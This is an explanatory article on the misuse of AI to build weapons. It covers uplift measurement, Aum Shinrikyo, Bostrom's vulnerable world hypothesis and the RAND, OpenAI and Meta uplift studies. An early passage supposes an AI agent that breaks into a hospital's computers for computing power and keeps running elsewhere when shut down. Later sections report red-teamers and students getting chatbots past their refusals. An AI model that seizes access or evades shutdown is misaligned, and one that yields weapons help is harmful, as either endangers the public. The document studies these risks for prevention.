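# Human misuse of advanced AI to build weapons, and how it differs from AI acting on its own goals

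## What the scenario is and how AI assistance is measured

The misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) to build weapons is one of the main subjects of AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The models involved are the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and "agents", which work through long computer tasks with little supervision. An operator is the person, group or state that directs such a model towards a goal. In the scenario that worries researchers, an operator wants a weapon but lacks the training, staff or time to make one, and a capable model supplies part of what is missing. The weapon may be biological, chemical, nuclear or conventional, or software that breaks into other people's computers.

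Misuse means harm that the operator intends and the AI helps to bring about. The model may do exactly what the operator asked, without malfunctioning. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse*, an introduction from a careers-advice organisation, argues that large companies and powerful governments are the most likely to control AI that could create new weapons of mass destruction. A terrorist group might still gain access to such AI by tricking an existing model past its safeguards (the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help), stealing a model, or taking an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and modify.

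### The same harm, with and without a human order

Loss of control is a separate concern, in which AI systems act against the wishes of those responsible for them, who cannot reliably stop or correct them. In two hypothetical cases, a hospital's computers fail and its patient records become unreadable. In the first, a case of misuse, a criminal gang tells an AI agent to break in and lock the records for ransom, and the agent obeys. In the second, a case of loss of control, a company gives an agent an ordinary task that needs a lot of computing power. The agent breaks into the hospital's computers to get it, ruins the records in the process, and continues from other machines when the company tries to shut it down.

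The hospital suffers the same loss either way, but the remedies differ. In the first case, police can look for the gang, and the model's developer can refuse to serve it. In the second case, nobody ordered the break-in, so the remedy has to involve how the developer trained the agent, what the company allowed it to access, and whether the off-switch works. That agent is also misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or operators intend. Misalignment alone is not loss of control. If the company had halted the agent at the first intrusion, the agent would still have been misaligned, but the incident would have been minor.

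Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about the two dangers separately in a 2023 survey, which 80,000 Hours summarises. One item described a powerful AI with wrongly set goals that develops and uses weapons, and another described AI that lets dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. Of the researchers who answered this part of the survey, 73% felt substantial or extreme concern about the second scenario.

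Some cases are hard to classify as either misuse or loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that an AI system could undermine human control because someone designed or instructed it to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people could cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. In such cases a person intentionally starts something that nobody then controls, which is one reason researchers dispute whether the two risks are separate at all.

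### Uplift, and why a test score does not measure it

An operator who misuses AI might have succeeded without it. Researchers therefore use the term "uplift" for how much better, faster or more often someone succeeds with AI than with the best tools they would otherwise have. The same answer can give different operators different amounts of uplift. If a model recites a passage from a published textbook, an operator who already owns the book gains nothing, but one who would have needed six months to find and understand the passage saves that time.

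A figure for uplift therefore means little without its baseline, and baselines vary. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) compares the company's models with the internet, the most accessible alternative. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's rules on biological weapons use the tools available in 2021 as the baseline, and Google DeepMind's rules on cyberattacks use a world without generative AI. A developer could also compare each new model with the models already on the market. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says this comparison has some value but warns that it can hide a fast-growing total. If each of ten successive releases helped operators 10% more than the one before, each increase would look small, but the tenth release would help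 them about 2.6 times as much as the model available at the start.

Organizations use the term "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties uplift studies to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI rarely uses the term, but when it does, it has meant the improvement from one model version to the next. Some company safety rules take effect at "material uplift", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one such rule for not specifying how much uplift counts as material.

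A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score a model, and it involves no comparison of this kind. A high score shows that the model can produce good answers, but not whether the operator would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer, or be able to carry out a right one. It also does not show whether a search engine would have been nearly as useful.

Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have a model's help with people who don't. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study for Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had non-experts write plans for hypothetical attacks. Some had only public tools such as a search engine, some had a model from the start, and some planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. This design let the researchers separate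 help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group each came from. They sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed material uplift in only one of four weapon domains, radiological weapons.

A good written plan is not enough to build a weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that the evaluations then in use did not strongly support the claim that amateurs could build biological weapons with AI, partly because those tests arguably missed physical bottlenecks. To test for these bottlenecks, researchers need to watch people work with real equipment, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends. Laws and treaties limit such studies with actual weapons, so researchers substitute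 harmless tasks that require similar skills, and the results apply to weapons only to the extent that the tasks resemble weapons work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats benchmarks as an early screen that shows when a fuller study is worthwhile.

Hacking is a partial exception because an AI agent can do much of the work itself. Researchers can test the agent without human participants in a cyber range, a simulated network where they can run attacks safely. Almost everything the agent achieves is uplift for an operator who cannot hack, but most of it may not be uplift for a professional hacking team.

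### Who gains, and from what kind of help

Novice uplift goes to people without training in the field, and expert uplift goes to people who already have it. But for the chemical, biological and radiological tasks in the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues required even novices to have taken at least one college-level course in a relevant subject, and excluded anyone with a finished degree in it. Anterola and colleagues use four tiers for biology: a novice with basic science, a person with master's-level training, an expert team with laboratory access, and a state programme.

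AI's contribution depends on what the operator lacks. A novice lacks nearly everything and can gain from plain explanation, but also has the most ways to fail. Trained people may need only a skill from a neighbouring field, or a few months of saved labour. A state programme can hire the specialists it wants, so AI would probably help it work faster and perhaps reach designs that its own staff would not have. Outsiders can rarely check this because much of the relevant information is secret. Bengio and colleagues describe an unresolved debate over whether AI mainly enables novices or makes skilled attackers more efficient. For hacking, the answer may vary with the attack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different kinds of attack from expert and AI-generated estimates, and found that AI did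 not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers.

Much of the debate about novices in biology concerns tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Anthropic's example is the subtle visual cues an experienced scientist uses to judge the timing of a reaction. If such skill is indispensable and only practice can teach it, a novice with perfect written instructions will still fail. But models can already supply some of what people used to learn only in the lab, for instance by suggesting why a procedure went wrong. The trials of 2025 and 2026 gave mixed results on how much this helps novices.

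The same help is often dual use, meaning it serves both peaceful and harmful ends. A model that explains a failed experiment is useful to a vaccine researcher, and one that finds a flaw in a program is useful to the engineer repairing it. A developer who removes the dangerous knowledge therefore also removes part of the product's value.

### Counting attacks

Uplift to one operator is still not a measure of danger to everyone else. A simple formula connects them:

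expected successful attacks = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds

"Expected" here means a statistical average, so 0.1 expected attacks per decade is about one per century. The table applies the formula to one decade. All its numbers are invented and describe no real weapon.

| Case | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 10 | 0.001% | 0.0001 |
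| Novices, chance up twentyfold | 10 | 0.02% | 0.002 |
| Trained people without AI | 2 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Trained people, chance up by half | 2 | 7.5% | 0.15 |
| Trained people, one more attempt | 3 | 5% | 0.15 |
| Trained people, both changes | 3 | 7.5% | 0.225 |
| Novices, chance up twentyfold and many more attempts | 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.2 |

The novices' chance of success rises twentyfold, which adds 0.0019 expected attacks. The trained people's chance rises only by half, from 5% to 7.5%, but this adds 0.05 expected attacks, about 26 times as many. A third attempt by the trained people at the original 5% chance would also add 0.05.

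In the last row, AI also encourages a hundred times as many novices to try, and they would then account for more expected attacks than the trained people do after either change alone. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) used similar reasoning to argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to make one. The case for worrying about novices therefore depends heavily on how many would try, which no laboratory trial can measure.

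Murray and colleagues model the number of attempts as the number of attackers times the attempts each makes in a year. Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm added by AI. They multiply the expected number of successful attacks by the harm from each, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. They also break the chance of success into stages, all of which the attacker must complete. For example, a hypothetical project with three stages that each have a 50% chance of success and a fourth with a 1% chance would succeed about once in 800 attempts. If AI made the first three stages certain, the chance of success would rise eightfold, but only to 1%.

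### Why the weapon matters

For biological weapons, the hardest stages are mostly physical. Anterola and colleagues distinguish stages limited mainly by information, which a language model can supply, from those limited by materials or practised skill. They found too little evidence to quantify the risk. The material obstacles may be shrinking, since Anthropic notes that laboratory supplies have become cheaper and more standardised. Biological weapons differ from others in how much harm a successful attack could do, because a contagious disease can spread far beyond the people the attacker meant to harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that costs favour the attacker. Defenders can use AI to detect outbreaks and design vaccines, but the vaccines must still be manufactured and distributed while the disease spreads.

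A cyberattack requires little beyond computers and network access, so an attacker with good advice does not need anything comparable to laboratory skill to carry it out. Attackers can easily copy a working program and use it against many targets within hours. Defenders can use the same AI models to find flaws in their software before attackers do. However, Bengio and colleagues observe that operators of critical services hesitate to adopt AI tools without standard ways of checking their quality, a constraint that attackers do not face.

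Estimates of harm from AI-assisted hacking can change a good deal when they account for defence. In an illustrative calculation, Anterola and colleagues estimated that a publicly available model with strong hacking abilities would add $67.9 billion in harm a year, without counting defensive AI. When they assumed that defenders cancelled three quarters of the harm from routine, high-volume crime, the figure fell to $30.7 billion. These totals depend on the researchers' assumptions, and most of the harm comes from many small crimes. 80,000 Hours thinks cyberattacks alone are unlikely to threaten human survival, and worries more that one might open the way to nuclear or biological weapons.

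Conventional weapons, such as explosives and armed drones, also depend on materials and practice, but their effects stay near the target and do not reproduce. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang judge in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) that AI help with planning will probably raise the number of terrorist attempts and their success rate, while physical obstacles limit how severe the attacks become. Attacks can multiply without AI. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and there were 260 in the first half of 2023 alone. Kempkey and colleagues find that human skill is what has passed between conflict zones and armed groups so far.

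## Before chatbots: early warnings that technology would widen access to weapons

### A rich cult that failed at biology

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, released the nerve agent sarin on three lines of the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring about 1,000. Nine months earlier, the cult had used sarin in the city of Matsumoto in an attack that eventually killed eight people and harmed more than 500.

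Aum had begun with biological weapons, which hurt nobody. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, the cult set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990. Its attacks that year went unnoticed because the toxin it had made was harmless. In 1993 it released anthrax over a neighbourhood, where some pets and birds died and residents complained of a smell, but no people were harmed.

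Analysts explain the failure in different ways. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) reasons that if a cult with money, dedicated staff and strong motivation failed, mass killing with biological weapons may be far harder than many people had alleged. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a longer study, which Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) updated in *Aum Shinrikyo*. The team interviewed leading members of the cult, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Danzig attributed the failure to a lack of tacit knowledge. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that he said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained person can make a chemical agent by following a recipe.

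Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, also stresses organisation. In a book reviewed on Eukaryote Writes Blog, she compares Aum with the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African state programmes, all of which spent heavily for little military result. Secrecy was one cause, because senior managers had to take their subordinates' results largely on trust and bad work could go undetected. If she is right, good technical answers would have solved only part of Aum's problem.

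Less reassuringly, Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failures did not dissuade the Aum cult. He counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make biological weapons and spread them through the air: Aum's and the anthrax letters sent to US media and Congress in 2001. Two cases are too few to estimate how often a group with Aum's resources would fail.

### Predictions of easier weapons

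*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes how, in the years after the subway attack, several senior US public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. Those deadlines passed without such an attack. In June 2002 President George W. Bush warned that "small groups could attain a catastrophic power to strike great nations", which *A Policymaker's Guide* quotes as the most prominent statement of the fear.

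Other writers expected the danger to come from cheaper biology. One wrote in 2003 that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off", and another in 2008 imagined people of average intelligence creating new organisms in their garages. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, calls the idea that amateur biology would equip terrorists one of several "myths" about the field. These predictions mostly concerned access to tools and instructions, and Aum's history suggests that such access is not enough on its own.

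### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the worry in its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, because technologies cannot be un-invented. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

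Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Only nine states have such bombs, which Bostrom credits partly to international treaties and other efforts to stop their spread. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could try to ban nuclear physics and confiscate the materials, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the secret and people would hide some of the materials. Bostrom describes a pessimistic version of this history in which society collapses, and an optimistic one in which many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant surveillance.

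The hypothesis itself is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features:

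- States cannot reliably detect and stop individuals or small groups who are preparing an illegal act.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People and states have very varied motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

The argument about individuals depends largely on the third feature. A randomly chosen person has a small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, whether from ideology, revenge, delusion or curiosity, so in a large enough population somebody will want to. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would be more than 7,700 people in a world of 7.7 billion. Nearly all of them currently lack the means to cause mass destruction.

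The more damage a weapon does in one use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a weapon that takes a team of five semi-skilled people a year to make. Most cities would probably survive if each team made one small nuclear device, but civilisation would probably end within a few years if the weapon were a disease that could kill billions from a single release, because only one team would have to succeed. He names Aum and al-Qaeda as groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them.

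Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing attackers would lower this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a future technology. If the number could lie anywhere between one and a thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the supply of attackers would protect the world in only about a tenth of cases.

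Bostrom therefore looks mainly to two other remedies, effective global governance and policing that can stop almost any individual in time. He describes an extreme form of this policing, in which everyone wears a device that streams video and sound to monitoring stations. He acknowledges that such surveillance could entrench despotic governments, and gives no overall verdict on whether to build it. He also favours developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, though he doubts that this alone would be enough. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

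### Objections to Bostrom

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that nobody had produced a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also feared that planning around extreme and very unlikely cases would lead to bad policy. The first point counts against people who say the trend is already visible, but less so against Bostrom, who is concerned about a discovery that could come suddenly, with no earlier trend in the data.

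In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that Bostrom's urn is too crude a model because invention is not random. New technologies build on existing ones, so researchers could map the possibilities and identify dangerous lines of development before anyone pursues them. Bostrom partly allows for this by suggesting that the balls could have textures that hint at their colour, and he accepts that society should avoid some lines of research. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* says the urn makes disaster look inevitable if people keep drawing balls, although Bostrom does not claim that it is.

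Ćirković also objects to the remedy, because intrusive surveillance could create some of the attackers it is meant to catch. Membership of the apocalyptic residual can change, and he proposes that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant part of it. His main illustration is a character from a novel, so this is a hypothesis rather than a finding. Still, it exposes a gap in Bostrom's argument, which does little to explain where the willing attackers come from.

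A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that Bostrom considers mass surveillance necessary only if a sufficiently dangerous technology exists, though some readers think he calls for it outright. The commenter's reading is fair, but Bostrom also warns that there may be no time to build a surveillance system after the danger becomes clear, which gives governments a reason to prepare one in advance.

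### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Bostrom's argument depends on a weapon being easy to make. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson asked what happens when making one takes many steps. *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) compares many poorly resourced people with a few powerful actors, such as governments. It models a biological attack as a chain of steps from intent to release, all of which the actor must complete.

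The model makes two assumptions about power, meaning an actor's resources and ability. Power follows a power-law distribution, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero for the weakest actors to near certainty for the strongest. For actors at one level of power, and with steps of equal difficulty, the calculation is in essence:

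expected attacks = number of actors × share who intend an attack × (chance of passing one step)^(number of steps)

This is the expected-attacks formula with the chance of success split into steps. The number of steps is an exponent, so it strongly affects the result. The table compares 1,000,000 weak actors, each with a 10% chance of passing each step, with 1,000 strong actors, each with a 90% chance. In both groups, one in a thousand actors intends an attack. All the numbers are invented.

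| Steps | Expected attacks, weak actors | Expected attacks, strong actors | Share from strong actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.81 | 7% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 42% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 87% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.53 | 99.8% |

With six steps, almost all the danger comes from the strong actors, even though the weak ones outnumber them a thousand to one. Weak actors account for most of the danger when there are only two steps. Sandberg and Nelson likewise conclude that, in general, a powerful actor is the likely culprit if an attack happens, but weaker actors can quickly become the greater danger as the number of steps falls. "Easy nukes" is the extreme case, with hardly any steps.

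They also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits an actor most, so a tool that lets people bypass it could have a large effect. These results come from a simplified model in which the steps are independent, and they do not measure how many steps a real attack takes or how many people intend one. A later report, GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applied a similar calculation to AI, with numbers drawn from historical cases and expert judgement.

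### AI enters the argument

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), the first broad survey of deliberate misuse of AI, came out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. It covered existing technologies and those plausible within five years. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic. They distinguished their subject from AI safety research, which they described as concerned with unintended harm. They also excluded dangers that arise from competition between actors who mean no harm, which a 2019 classification treated as a third category alongside accidents and misuse.

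The researchers' main prediction was that AI would let more people carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets. A scammer must normally choose between sending a generic message to thousands of people and spending hours researching and writing a convincing one for a single victim. They reasoned that software that does the research and writing would remove much of that trade-off, and the attacker might not even need to speak the victim's language. They also expected attacks that people could not carry out unaided, such as realistically imitating a particular voice or controlling a large swarm of drones, and thought attacks would become better targeted and harder to trace.

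Brundage and colleagues predicted that automation would let people with little skill do things that had previously required a lot of it. They added that AI could make people more willing to attack, because it lets them stay anonymous and psychologically distant from their victims. AI would then increase both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds.

The researchers did not settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run, and they cautioned that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts. They proposed further study of topics including risk assessment before publication and central control of access to powerful systems. In the digital and physical scenarios, AI mostly performs a task for the attacker, such as finding software flaws or guiding a robot that carries a bomb. The later worry about chatbots is that they can also teach an attacker how to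 do the work.

### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, to speak about how others might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins normally used their software to design medicines and avoid harmful side effects, but for the talk they directed it towards toxicity. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 candidate molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. These included known chemical weapons and many new substances that the software rated as more toxic than an existing nerve agent.

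The result made the researchers uneasy, and they stopped without narrowing down the list or making or testing anything on it. Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published an account in a scientific journal in 2022, and the team briefed the White House science office.

The exercise showed how little separates the peaceful and harmful uses of such a tool. Urbina said the work felt no different from the company's ordinary projects. The exercise also showed that specialists who already had the software could generate ideas for toxic molecules very quickly. The results included known weapons, which suggests that the output was not random, but the toxicity of the new molecules was still only a computer's prediction.

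Experts differed on whether this brought anyone closer to a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. Elana Fertig, a computational scientist at Johns Hopkins University, replied that generating so many candidates so easily could still speed up the process. The experiment cannot settle the question because it had no comparison group and ended before any physical work. Aum had killed people with an agent that chemists had known for decades, so a shortage of new molecules had not held it back.

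The researchers proposed checking users' credentials before giving them access and limiting how many molecules each could generate. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought such rules could be premature until someone showed that the technology would readily help people develop weapons. Urbina and his colleagues were professionals using their own specialised software, so their experiment could not show what AI would do for a novice.

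## 2023 and 2024: the first tests of whether language models help

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anyone who could type a question could use it, so concern about misuse spread from chemists using specialist tools to the general public using chatbots. OpenAI invited experts on weapons of mass destruction to try early versions of its next model, GPT-4. One of them, Lauren Kahn, said in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) that the detailed, procedural answers were "a little bit novel" but did not alarm her. Nobody had rigorously compared GPT-4 with other ways of finding the same information.

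In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink called it an open question whether chatbots taught dual-use topics better than search engines did. He thought they might come to do so because they can combine many sources, explain a topic at a beginner's level, and raise points a beginner would not know to ask about. Aum's chief biologist, a trained virologist, may not have understood the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces, which a chatbot could have explained.

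### A classroom exercise at MIT

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked GPT-4 and other chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses, pointed to published laboratory protocols, and discussed how an unskilled person might obtain materials and help. They refused only occasionally, and one group met no refusals. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

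The exercise could not measure uplift because it had no control group working without a chatbot. Much of what the chatbots supplied came from published papers, and a group with only a search engine might have found those papers within the hour or might have needed a month. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices. Each group reported its own findings, and no independent expert scored them.

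Soice and colleagues described their work as a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of experiments. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a novice through reliably causing a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one. The exercise did show that the safeguards of early 2023 often failed to stop such conversations. To reduce the danger, the researchers proposed having outsiders test models before release, screening all DNA orders, and removing the most dangerous papers from training data. They estimated that these papers made up less than 1% of the publications in PubMed, a large index of biomedical research.

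### RAND's 15 teams

RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) added the missing comparison. In the study, 45 researchers from RAND and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific worked in teams of three, playing malicious groups planning a biological attack. The main comparison used 12 teams, and RAND suggested that each include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models well.

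Each team received one of four scenarios. In one, the planners belonged to a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe, and in another they worked for a private military company. For every scenario, all three teams had the internet, one of them also had a chatbot, and another had a different chatbot. RAND assigned the teams at random. It did not name the chatbots, which dated from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

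Four specialists in biology and four in security judged the feasibility of each plan from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans alone, then met for two days to discuss their disagreements and scored the plans again. An attack has to work both biologically and operationally, so RAND multiplied the two scores and took the square root. A plan with 5 for biology and 1 for operations received about 2.2, less than a plan with 3 for each.

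Plans from teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, slightly worse than the 3.52 average for internet-only teams. If chatbots made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%. None of the plans was detailed and accurate enough to support an effective attack.

RAND also gave chatbots to three teams with other backgrounds. Two had experience of operations but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team was skilled at getting past a chatbot's refusals, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. That score is not quite comparable with the others, because only four judges assessed the plan and it did not go through the two-day meeting that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half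 a point on average. RAND found that the team's result came mainly from careful reading of scientific papers. The differences between teams appeared to matter more than access to a chatbot.

### OpenAI's hundred participants

Later in January 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger study, in which people worked alone. (LLM stands for large language model.) Fifty participants were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4.

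Every participant did five research tasks covering the stages of making a biological threat, from first idea to release. Each task concerned a different agent, so nobody learned a complete process. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and the typical participant finished in about three. Specialists from Gryphon Scientific scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. The accuracy score measured whether an answer included every key step, and participants who missed an early step also lost the points for later ones. The completeness score measured whether the answer gave the details needed to carry out those steps.

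Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI warned that the completeness gains might partly reflect the length of GPT-4's answers, since people who search the internet do not write down everything they find. Participants with GPT-4 were not faster, and their answers were not more original. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

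None of these gains was statistically significant, but that depended on how OpenAI tested them. It compared the groups separately on each task and measure, and with many comparisons, at least one is likely to show a large gap by luck. OpenAI therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, each p-value must fall below 0.5%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction, the difference would have been significant.

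Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued in a blog post that OpenAI should not have used the correction. He said it is meant to stop researchers from searching many unrelated measures for a lucky result, while this study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. His argument is persuasive for accuracy, but OpenAI set out to measure five outcomes, and accuracy was only one of them. Marcus also noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached a high score with GPT-4 than without it, which he compared to five coins landing the same way up. That comparison overstates the evidence, because the same people did all five tasks and so the results were not independent.

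OpenAI itself doubted that statistical significance was the right standard. Significance tests mostly guard against false alarms, but in a study of dangerous abilities, missing a real danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

Meta ran a similar study before releasing Llama 3, an open-weight model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3, which could search the web, run code and consult a library of several hundred scientific papers. Meta found no significant uplift and judged the risk of release to be low. If the study had missed a real effect, the mistake would have mattered more than at OpenAI, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

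### Why "no significant difference" did not mean "no effect"

RAND's press release said that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this might overstate a result that concerned only planning. The report itself is more careful, and says that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

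One reason for caution is that small studies have low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting an effect that really exists. On one of OpenAI's five tasks, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 (16%) reached an accuracy score of at least 8, compared with 1 of the 25 experts without it (4%), a fourfold difference.

Suppose that GPT-4 made no difference and the same five experts would have succeeded anyway. There are 2,118,760 ways to distribute five successes among 50 people, and 369,380 of them put at least four successes in the GPT-4 group:

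369,380 ÷ 2,118,760 ≈ 17%

Luck alone would produce a gap this favourable to GPT-4 about one time in six, so the study could not rule it out. With one success in the internet-only group, the GPT-4 group would have needed six to bring that probability below 5%. The study could easily have missed an effect that made experts four or five times as likely to succeed.

RAND's comparison was even weaker because it had only 12 teams. Mouton and colleagues stated that their sample was large enough to detect a change of about one point on the nine-point scale. But if the true gain were exactly one point, about half of such studies would measure a smaller gain by chance and miss statistical significance. Their published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A gain of 0.8 would have raised the average internet-only plan from 3.5 to 4.3, which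 is still poor on RAND's scale.

Larger samples are expensive, and OpenAI also limited its numbers partly because every participant learns something about making biological threats. Researchers have therefore kept running small studies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared the new model Beam with a rival, Kimi K3, in groups of ten. Nine people with Beam and eight with Kimi scored zero, so the comparison depended on the other three people.

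The models' refusals also make the early results hard to interpret. One of RAND's two chatbots refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to the internet. The other was more willing to answer, but its users spent time getting past its safeguards and checking its facts. RAND therefore measured only how much chatbots helped with their safeguards on, and an attacker might prefer a model without safeguards.

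OpenAI gave its experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the ordinary version, and some spent considerable time trying to get around its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The experts' accuracy improved over three times as much as the students', but the experts had both more training and a less restricted model, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

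Finally, all three controlled studies tested only written answers, so they could not show how much a chatbot would help in the laboratory. A chatbot that adds little to a plan might still be valuable months later, when an experiment has failed and the operator does not know why. Researchers did not publish results from trials in real laboratories until 2025 and 2026.

### The sceptics' case

In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues published the fullest sceptical review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which examined whether the evidence justified the attention that governments and companies were giving to biological risks from AI. They opened their conclusion with Carl Sagan's maxim that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Some of the 13 researchers worked at universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and others at Cohere and Mistral AI, which develop language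 models.

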